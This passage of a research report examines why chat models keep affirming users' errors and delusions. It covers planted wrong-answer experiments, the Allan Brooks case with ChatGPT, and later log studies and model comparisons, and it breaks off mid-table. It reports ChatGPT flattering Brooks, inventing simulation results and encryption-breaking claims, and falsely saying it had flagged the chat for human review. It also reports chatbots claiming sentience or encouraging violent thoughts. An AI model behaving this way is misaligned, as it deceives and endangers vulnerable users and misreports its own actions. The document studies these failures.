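On this account, errors should cluster but need not become more common over time. In the example, the error rate averaged over many runs stays at 4.4% for every question, because a few runs go badly and the rest go slightly better than average. The average would rise if the model made mistakes that the people who wrote its training text would not have made, perhaps because it is worse at arithmetic, and then continued the text as if a careless writer had made them.

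Real models also depart from the ideal predictor in these calculations. When the order of the data does not matter, the forecasts of any predictor that follows the rules of probability must not drift, on average, as it adds its own samples. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found violations. The menu figures therefore explain a tendency better than they estimate the behavior of any particular model.

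### Ten wrong answers about apples

A 2023 experiment tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 shows "incorrectness cascades", in which wrong answers in the context lead to more wrong answers. The questions were very easy and had two options, such as whether apples are red or blue. Before the final question, the context contained up to ten earlier questions, each answered wrongly in the model's turn. The experimenter ran each of ten system prompts 100 times for every number of wrong answers from one to ten. A bug badly distorted the first results, so the figures here are the corrected ones.

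Seven of the prompts gave similar results, including one with no added instruction and others that told the model to answer correctly or to be honest. One or two wrong answers made little difference, but each further one raised the error rate by roughly seven percentage points, to about 70% after ten wrong answers. Random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%, so confusion cannot explain the result. The higher rate fits an inference that the writer of this text gets things wrong.

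Some instructions made the change much faster. One told the model to match the accuracy of its earlier answers, and another told it to choose at the start between a character who is always right and one who is always wrong. With either instruction, the error rate was above 90% after four or more wrong answers. Claiming in the prompt that the model had an IQ of 1,000 rather than 100 made no significant difference, though the experimenter had expected praise of its intelligence to strengthen the effect.

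Under most prompts, GPT-3.5 changed much more gradually than a popular argument at the time suggested, as if it began with a strong expectation of correct answers. The argument held that one bad line could be enough to turn a chatbot bad permanently, because only a bad character would produce such a line, and a bad character can also pretend to be good. Experiments on drifting characters have since tested longer and more natural conversations.

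The experiment does not show that GPT-3.5 would start a cascade by itself, because the experimenter chose every error and the model never continued from answers it had given. Ten wrong answers in a row about the color of apples might also be reasonable evidence that someone wants wrong answers.

### Teaching a model to discount itself

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to make the model treat its own words as interventions. Nobody can simply delete $P(a \mid \theta)$ from a trained language model, which only outputs probabilities for the next token. They therefore proposed changing the training:

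1. The training program draws a hidden fact and shows it to an expert, but not to the model.
2. The model predicts what the expert will say, then draws a statement of its own from that prediction. The model's statement goes into the context.
3. The expert reveals what they would have said at that point. The model's penalty is $-\log P(\text{the expert's statement})$, and the program then discards the expert's statement.
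4. For text that comes from outside, the model learns by ordinary prediction.

The third step is called counterfactual teaching because the model learns from what the expert would have said instead. In the menu example, the model says "burgers", and then an expert who has read the menu makes the next statement. Over many rounds, the expert says "burgers" only half the time, so the model learns to keep its prediction at 0.5.

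This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. A recording can't replace the expert because it doesn't show what the expert would have said after a statement the expert never made. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. The model also has to learn what each token means when the model wrote it and when someone else did. The labels on chat turns help with this, except where the text is prefill.

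Reinforcement learning may have some of the same effect, since it trains a model on its own outputs. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* points out that an overconfident agent earns less reward, so training pushes it toward accurate confidence. But a badly designed reward can reinforce other bad behavior, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model also discourages corrections to its confidence.

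Douglas and colleagues tested further training on a toy problem, a lock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code stay fixed and five change from game to game. They first trained a small model on recorded games by experts who always knew the code, so it learned to expect that its own guesses would open the lock too. They then trained it on its own games, with failures marked as failures. The gap between its predictions of success and the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% before, so the training mainly taught it to recognize when it had failed.

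For full-size language models, the evidence is less direct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the models corrected the error 64.5% less often on average when it was in their own turn. Reasoning models, which learn to check and revise their work, showed little or no gap. Training one small model on 5,306 examples rich in self-correction cut its gap by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the gap by 89.3% on average, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so without the added word.

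These results support the view that training can undo a model's excessive trust in its own text, though they do not show that reinforcement learning is necessary, since Tsui's small model learned from written examples. The main test also used planted errors. When Tsui presented models with mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected, but attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

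A model has to distinguish its own words from other people's before it can discount them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models make this distinction. The paper measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Entropy was three to four times lower when a chat model processed its own output than when it processed other text. In the large models tested, entropy was also lower on a model's own replies than on other models' replies to the same questions. A base model, which has had no chat training, showed almost no such difference. In one family of models, the difference first appeared during training on written examples, before any reinforcement learning.

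So chat models recognize their own text, but in these tests they were more confident about what came next when they did. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether the models also give their own claims less weight as evidence. The tests used older models and simple prompts, not long tasks in which an agent's text alternates with tool results.

### Calculations, guesses and echoes

The theory predicts the most self-delusion when a model lacks information that the people it learned from had, and gets little outside evidence to make up for it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations are informative enough. A coding agent that sees a clear test failure should therefore recover more easily than one with only ambiguous evidence about whether a server is real. The theory gives no reason to expect the entrenched guess to be harmful, since a guess that happens to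 be correct becomes entrenched in the same way.

It is also unclear how the theory applies to written reasoning. Under the intervention rule, a model should learn nothing about a hidden fact from its own words, which is right for a guess about a menu. But a model that multiplies two large numbers step by step reaches an answer it could not have given at once, and it should use that answer. If it discounted everything it wrote, it would lose the benefit of thinking. *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* allows for this exception, but its argument offers no way to tell a sound calculation from an invented fact when both appear in the same chain of reasoning.

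The correct rule can also fail if the model's words return from outside. Ortega and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's text enters a web corpus and later training on that corpus confirms the model's errors. A user can also repeat the model's words back to it within a minute. If a customer who has never seen the menu says "burgers" only because the chatbot did, the model receives the word as an observation. Although nobody has read the menu, the probability of burgers then rises to 0.9 even under the correct rule, unless the model allows for the echo.

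## The Allan Brooks conversations with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, spent about three weeks discussing a supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. He had no history of mental illness, but he came to believe he had found a way to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. In a delusional spiral like this one, a user's false beliefs and a model's affirmations strengthen each other. Brooks often repeated ChatGPT's claims back to it as questions, so the model received its own claims in a user's words.

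The dated excerpts below come mostly from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers wrote for his lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawyers were arguing his side and chose what to quote. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, working independently of the lawyers, analyzed the more than one million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission.

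### From pi to broken encryption

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and talk about movies. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms, and it correctly answered that pi is a circle's circumference divided by its diameter. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

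Brooks and ChatGPT then developed a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and called it revolutionary. When Brooks asked whether "our temporal math theory" solved many mathematical mysteries, ChatGPT replied that it might offer a new layer of mathematics if they were right "in even a partial sense". The later replies that his lawyers quote do not include this condition.

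When Brooks kept asking for proof, ChatGPT said that it had run simulations and that they had worked. It also claimed that the theory could break standard encryption. Such a flaw would be an emergency, so Brooks warned the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian police and others in emails that ChatGPT drafted. When nobody answered, ChatGPT wrote that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable" and that people were silent because the discoveries were so serious. Officials would also ignore such emails if they were nonsense, but ChatGPT had explained the silence without questioning the discovery.

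| Stage | What Brooks supplied | What ChatGPT supplied |
|---|---|---|
| First talks | Questions about pi and a vague remark about dimensions | A correct definition, then strong praise |
| The theory | According to his lawyers, the idea that numbers change over time | The name, and the claim that it was revolutionary |
| Proof | Requests for evidence | Reports of successful simulations, and the claim about encryption |
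| Warnings | The contacts, which he found using his professional skills | Urging, draft emails, and advice to call himself an "independent security researcher" |
| Silence | News that nobody had replied, and growing fear | The surveillance claim, and a "moral obligation" to keep going |

Brooks supplied the interest, the persistence and apparently the initial idea for the theory. But ChatGPT introduced the claims that made the matter urgent, at least in the published excerpts, and each claim depended on the one before it. Adler also found stranger exchanges, in which ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die.

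### Fifty requests for a reality check

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of this was real. His lawyers count more than 50 times and write that ChatGPT reassured him every time. Once he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy."

In the early hours of May 13, Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a "role playing loop" that existed only inside the conversation. This was close to the right diagnosis. ChatGPT replied that it was not roleplaying and cited his achievements as evidence, including that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys". But that claim was one of those in doubt, so citing it assumed what Brooks had asked ChatGPT to check. Other items on the list may have been true. The reply mentions fixing syntax errors and limiting the number of processes on Windows, which suggests that Brooks ran some of the code on his own computer,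 but code that runs without errors may still not do what he thought it did.

On May 19 Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was experiencing "some sort of mania". ChatGPT replied that the situation looked wild from outside, since Brooks had barely slept for days and was talking about a theory of everything, but that his brother had not seen the whole process. One reason it gave for ruling out a delusion was that Brooks had asked for "peer review, verification, and expert opinion", so it used his doubts as evidence that he could trust the discovery.

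ChatGPT's fifty reassurances did not count as independent checks, because they all came from the same source. Like the chatbot that had never seen the menu, ChatGPT was vouching for something it had not verified, and each reassurance added another confident statement to the conversation.

### The end, and a second set of false claims

As his fear grew, Brooks described the discoveries and their risks to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini put the chance that they were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". After asking Gemini and other chatbots for more feedback, he stopped believing in the discoveries. By then he had spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. In CP24's *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* (2025), Brooks described extreme anxiety and paranoia, and said the episode had ruined his career and that he was on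 disability.

Brooks also confronted ChatGPT. It defended the discovery at first, but after a long exchange it wrote that it had reinforced a narrative and that this "became a feedback loop". His lawyers present the reply as an acknowledgment of manipulation. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because Brooks was now arguing that the discovery was false and ChatGPT had again ended up agreeing with him.

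The false statements did not stop there. Adler describes what happened when Brooks said that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation:

1. ChatGPT wrote that it would escalate the matter internally "right now".
2. Brooks doubted this. ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually.
3. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT wrote that "multiple critical flags" were in and that the conversation was marked for human review.

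ChatGPT could do none of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot cannot trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. As with the discovery, each answer added detail to the false one before it, although this time Brooks was trying to undo the damage.

He then emailed OpenAI's support staff. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and the second offered general advice about hallucinations. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, a support agent eventually wrote that the case went beyond typical errors and pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards".

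### What OpenAI's own classifiers flagged

Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, some of them in safety research. He ran ChatGPT's replies through a set of classifiers, programs that label whether a message shows a given behavior. OpenAI had built the classifiers for research with MIT and made them public earlier in 2025, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

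In one conversation, the classifiers flagged 90.9% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for affirming that the user was unique. They flagged 85.9% for unwavering agreement, 83.2% for excessive validation and 81.8% for constant positivity. In one of the validating messages, ChatGPT told Brooks that his instinct was "dead on" when he was considering pressing the NSA harder.

Landymore gives two of these rates as if they covered everything ChatGPT sent Brooks, but Adler's chart covers only this conversation and includes a note that the rate varied between conversations. The rates would also be easier to interpret alongside those for ordinary chats, because a friendly chatbot may often trigger such classifiers. They do support Adler's practical point that OpenAI had tools that could identify this conversation. But they provide little evidence about what caused the flattery, because a model could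 score 90% whether it flatters everyone from the first message or was pushed into flattery by its own earlier outputs.

### Gemini with and without the history

Brooks had in effect run a fresh-copy test, but with another company's model. Gemini had different weights from ChatGPT and none of the history. It received the whole story at once, as a claim to assess, whereas ChatGPT had arrived at it in small steps. Gemini's answer shows that a chatbot of the time could reject the discovery from a short description. It does not show that ChatGPT's weights were at fault, because ChatGPT might have rejected the same description in a new conversation. The most helpful comparison would be to give a fresh copy of GPT-4o, the model Brooks's lawyers say he used, the same message he sent to Gemini.

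For their August 2025 New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continue Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT from different points. At each point, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. So, given the existing history, a model did not need ChatGPT's particular weights to go along with the delusion.

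The two Gemini results are the best evidence in the case that context mattered. Gemini dismissed the discovery when Brooks presented it in a first message, but went along with it after a long build-up. The comparison is loose because Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini, and because he asked it for a verdict while the reporters had it write the next reply in a friendly collaboration.

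The handover began after the spiral had started, so it does not show whether Claude or Gemini would have started one. All three companies train their chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so the models may share a weakness in their weights that a long history brings out. The history also contained Brooks's messages. He was excited, committed and short of sleep, and a model might have gone along with him even if ChatGPT's replies had been neutral. For Claude and Gemini, the test was not strictly one of self-generated context, because ChatGPT had written the earlier replies. Separating these influences requires controlled experiments that vary one side of the conversation at a time.

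Some evidence also points to ChatGPT's weights. Its praise for the remark about dimensions seems to have come early, before the conversation contained any grand claims to match. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The company said a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, the withdrawal came shortly before Brooks began his mathematical conversations, so that update cannot explain his case, but the version that replaced it may still have been too agreeable.

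Brooks's lawyers argue that the product must have changed, because he had used ChatGPT for nearly two years without trouble. A change in his topic could also explain the difference, since a chatbot does little harm by overpraising something like a pasta recipe.

### What memory may have carried

The transcripts cover several conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature made it less likely that a new chat would give Brooks a fresh start, because it saves details from one chat and supplies them in later ones. OpenAI turned the feature on by default. According to Tech Justice Law Project, the company expanded it in April 2025 so that the model could draw on more of what it had recorded about a user.

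Memory makes it harder to distinguish the user's text from the model's. Suppose Brooks asked about numbers that change over time and ChatGPT saved a note that he was developing a revolutionary theory. The next chat would begin with the model's judgment presented as a fact about him. This example is hypothetical, and the public excerpts do not include what ChatGPT actually saved. His lawyers allege that it stored his values, beliefs and tastes and used them to hold his attention. They cite a May 24 message in which ChatGPT listed his skipped meals and his calls to security agencies, but he could have mentioned these earlier in the same chat, so the message does not establish that ChatGPT drew on memory. At one point, the complaint also wrongly defines the memory feature as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data.

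### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The weights stay fixed, so it is the training's influence on the model's replies that degrades. OpenAI's example was a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules. The statement fits the handover result, but it does not separate the effect of length from that of the user's messages or the model's own.

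A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The running-sum experiments give this some support, since thinking protected models from errors in their history, but they tested arithmetic rather than delusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) then described an update to the default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI compared the update's safety with that of the August version of GPT-5 Instant, using other language models as graders. It did not compare either version with the GPT-4o that Brooks used.

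In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of risk. It reported that these improved safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they contain some errors. Like the memory feature, they carry notes forward into later replies, but their purpose is to keep warning signs in view. Brooks's messages might not have triggered them, since for most of the three weeks he sounded excited rather than at risk.

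### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 6, 2025, in one of seven cases that Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed together. He claims that ChatGPT's design was defective and negligent, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that it broke California's law on unfair competition, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Whether the behavior came from the model's weights or its context may matter less in court than in research, because OpenAI built both the model and the memory feature.

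The lawyers also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations. Three months before the suit, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company's goal was not to hold users' attention, though it did track whether they came back. In Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*, a spokesperson called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that OpenAI was reviewing the filings.

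On February 3, 2026, a judge granted the request, which OpenAI had supported, to coordinate Brooks's case with 11 others. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned. By August that judge was Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether Brooks's claims are true. The San Francisco litigation was still under way when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on December 1, 2026.

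## Tests of why models keep affirming delusions

A chatbot may keep affirming a delusion because the user keeps pressing it, training has made it agreeable, long contexts weaken its safeguards, or its own earlier affirmations make another more likely. Allan Brooks's conversations involved all four, so we can't tell from his case how much each contributed. Researchers have since examined the logs of more users, modeled the feedback loop mathematically, and given recorded delusional conversations to newer chatbots.

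### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The messages came from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

The team read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviors to look for, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and score how well it matched each definition. On 560 test messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It did worse on some rare behaviors. For example, it flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed only 82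 of them. The percentages for behaviors that nobody rechecked by hand are therefore approximate.

Chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined a nearly identical set of logs and found that chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs.

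In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33% of cases according to the paper's introduction and 17% according to its results section. The lower figure may have been confused with the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence, which was 16.7%.

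None of this establishes what caused the affirmations. A user who is becoming attached to a chatbot may write romantic messages and stay longer regardless of what the chatbot says. The participants also joined the study because something had gone wrong, so the logs contain few conversations in which a chatbot talked a user out of a strange idea. In Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), Moore said that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

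### How long each side's influence lasts

Mehta and colleagues used the order of the messages to estimate four influences: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each side's on itself. For the chatbot's message number $k$, their model has the form

$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user},k}+\beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self},k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ sets the baseline. Each $z$ rises when its source sends a delusional message and then decays exponentially with every chatbot turn. The $\beta$ values set the strength of each influence. The left-hand side is the log-odds, and adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A matching equation describes the user's messages.

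| Influence | Strength before decay | Turns until half is gone | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

A user's delusional message has a strong but brief effect. By these estimates, its influence falls from 5.68 to about 0.28 after two chatbot turns, while the influence of the chatbot's own message falls only from 1.25 to about 0.73. The remaining influence of several delusional replies also adds up. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed 1.09 of the average 1.33 of influence above the baseline on its messages, or about 82%, and the user contributed the other 18%.

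This split is probably less reliable than it looks. The model included a separate baseline for each person, but not for each conversation. If someone discussed work in one chat and a cosmic awakening in another, the delusional replies would cluster in the second chat even if no reply influenced the next, and the model could count that clustering as self-influence. The labels may have added to the problem, because the labeling program received the three preceding messages, so one delusional reply could have affected how it labeled the next few.

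Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they measured dependence over time, not causation. They considered it unethical to run an experiment that would draw people into delusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a milder test of a chatbot's influence on people, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In it, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and belief moved substantially in either direction. Later corrections reversed the increases in belief. Believing a conspiracy theory is different from having a delusion, but the result shows that a chatbot can change a user's beliefs as well as echo them.

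### A spiral without self-conditioning

A spiral can occur even if the chatbot ignores everything it said before. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out giving each a probability of 50%. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

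1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new pieces of evidence. Each points toward the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4.
3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot gives the reply that best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
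4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user must receive 12 more replies supporting that view than opposing it. An honest chatbot rarely gives that many more, because only 40% of its replies support the false view.

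If a user already says "dangerous" almost every time, the chance that the next reply supports this view is $0.4 + 0.6\pi$. When $\pi$ is above about 0.17, this chance exceeds one half, so the average reply strengthens the false belief. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, users became this sure significantly more often than with an honest chatbot.

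Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose the more agreeable of two true facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth, so at least one of the two supports the false belief 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$). For the user who always says "dangerous", the average reply strengthens the false belief once $\pi$, the probability that a reply is sycophantic, is above about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for real models, though it comes from a different kind of test.

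They also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them and tried to work out how often it did. These users spiraled much less, but when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiraled more than they did with an honest chatbot. At higher values, the flattery was easy to notice. For these users, flattery with true facts was harder to detect and more dangerous than flattery with invented facts.

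In this simulation, only the user's belief carries over from one round to the next. The chatbot's tendency to agree is fixed, and its earlier replies do not directly affect its later ones. Chandra and colleagues built this into the simulation, so it is not a finding about real chatbots. But because the simulation still produces long spirals, even with a perfectly rational user, a long spiral is not in itself evidence of self-conditioning.

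A psychiatric account of the loop also begins with the user. According to Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026), psychiatrists from King's College London and a German university describe an "amplification spiral" in which chatbots copy the user's way of speaking, produce highly personalized text and avoid contradicting people. All three behaviors are responses to the user, who supplies the material that the chatbot elaborates. But the psychiatrists think the chatbot may also help construct the delusion, and they do not estimate how much the user contributes.

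### The same history, different models

If a model's own affirmations were enough to keep it affirming a user's delusions, any model given a delusional history as its own should continue in the same way. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models. A researcher played Lee, a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5 Instant. The team then gave each model none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all of it, presenting the assistant's turns as the model's own. Each model then had to answer a new message from Lee, such as one about stopping his psychiatric medication. Raters who did not know which model had answered scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk and from 0 to 3 for safety.

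GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant stayed at low risk, and the first 50 turns made them safer. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 and GPT-5.2's from 1.71 to 2.71, because they challenged the delusion more and directed Lee to outside help more often. GPT-5.2 apologized for replies it had not written, saying, "Earlier, I should have redirected much more firmly".

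So a history of affirmations does not force a model to continue them. It can also give the model evidence that the user is unwell, which a single odd message may not provide. How a model responds to the history depends on its training. The experiment does not show which part of the history mattered, because Lee's distress, the assistant's affirmations and the length of the conversation increased together. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message.

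*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the real chat logs of 18 users. Each model answered every user message in an excerpt, with the original chatbot's earlier replies left in place. The new replies were not added to the conversation, so if a model pushed back on one message, that reply was missing from the history when it answered the next. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behavior in excerpts chosen for that behavior.

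| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 |

These models were available in spring 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. Given the same text, they ranged from almost never endorsing a delusion to doing so most of the time. The drop for GPT-4o is harder to interpret because most of the original replies also came from GPT-4o. The team had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second set of replies would probably look better anyway. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other conversations.

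The team then tested length by adding earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases, up from 30.0%. The added messages included more of the original chatbot's bad replies, which might have explained the increase, so the team fitted a statistical model that adjusted for how often the same behavior had appeared in earlier chatbot replies. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Length or the user's messages therefore seem to have a separate effect. But the adjustment is incomplete, because an earlier reply could encourage a delusion without showing the particular behavior the team was counting.

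Thinking did not protect models here as it did in the running-sum task. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behavior by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. The team found that a large Qwen model often described the conversation in its reasoning as role-play or creative writing, and used that to justify its reply.

A user's insistence can have little effect when the claim is simple. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which a user repeated one false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. Such a statement is much easier to reject than a long story about the user's destiny. The models' earlier replies were also mostly correct, which may have helped them stay correct, so the test does not isolate the user's influence.

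### Corrections that wore off

In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (2026), Kartikay Luthra changed one feature of a conversation at a time to try to find out why models affirm delusions. Luthra used simulated users adapted from the code for Tim Hua's *AI induced psychosis* (2025), a project that tested how models respond to users with psychosis. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen, though most tests used only Haiku.

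Luthra considered six explanations. The model might be trying to help, take the user for an expert, or be confused by emotional content. It might also treat human users differently from AI agents, be unable to criticize the claims, or not recognize how its own messages affect the user.

The results clearly count against the idea that the model affirms delusions because it can't recognize them. When Luthra presented the claims on their own, the model correctly criticized the ones it had affirmed in conversation. Neither telling the model about the user's seniority nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect, but each of these results comes from a few runs of one model. Haiku was more critical when talking to an AI agent, so it could apply more scrutiny than it usually gave to people.

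*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it. In its simulated conversations, models detected a user's distress whether or not it came with a delusion, but often failed to respond safely when there was a delusion.

Luthra also tried three ways of correcting a model mid-conversation: telling it at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own conduct. All three made the model push back. Each time, the simulated user then returned to the original claims, and within a few turns the model was affirming them again.

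Luthra suggests that the model was conditioning on its earlier affirmations, which outweighed a brief correction, but says this is untested. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot has no memory of its own replies, but it would also return to flattery after a correction because its tendency to agree never changes. The instruction to be honest may also have had less influence as the user sent more messages. The model's pushback was also part of its earlier text, so if self-conditioning explains the relapse, the affirmations must have influenced the model more than its more recent criticism did.

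### How to separate the causes

None of these experiments changed the assistant's replies while leaving the user's messages alone. Huang and colleagues' removal of earlier replies and Nam and colleagues' planted answers come closest, but neither involved delusions. To test Luthra's explanation, a researcher could do the following:

1. Record conversations in which a model affirms a simulated user's delusion for ten turns.
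2. Make copies with the same user messages but different assistant replies. One copy keeps the affirmations, one has neutral replies of the same length, and one has critical replies.
3. Add the same correction and the same critical reply to every copy, then have the user return to the delusion in fixed words.
4. Restart the model 100 times from each copy and record how often it affirms the delusion at each of the next five turns.

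If the earlier affirmations cause the relapse, the model should hold to the correction longer in a copy of the conversation with neutral replies. If the user's messages or a trained habit of agreeing cause it, the model should relapse equally fast in every copy. Length could not explain a difference, because the copies are equally long. In another copy, the user could quote the same affirmations as another chatbot's words. This would show whether it matters that the model takes them for its own, which mattered when Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its first answers.

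The tested model should write the replacement replies itself, because Macar and colleagues found that text from elsewhere often had little effect. The user's messages are harder to handle, since a message like "so you agree with me" makes no sense after a neutral reply. The researcher would have to choose messages that fit every copy of the conversation, which would make it less natural.

Changing the user's messages as well would allow the researcher to compare the two sides. Suppose the test gave these invented rates of affirming the delusion three turns after the correction:

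| | Neutral assistant replies | Affirming assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
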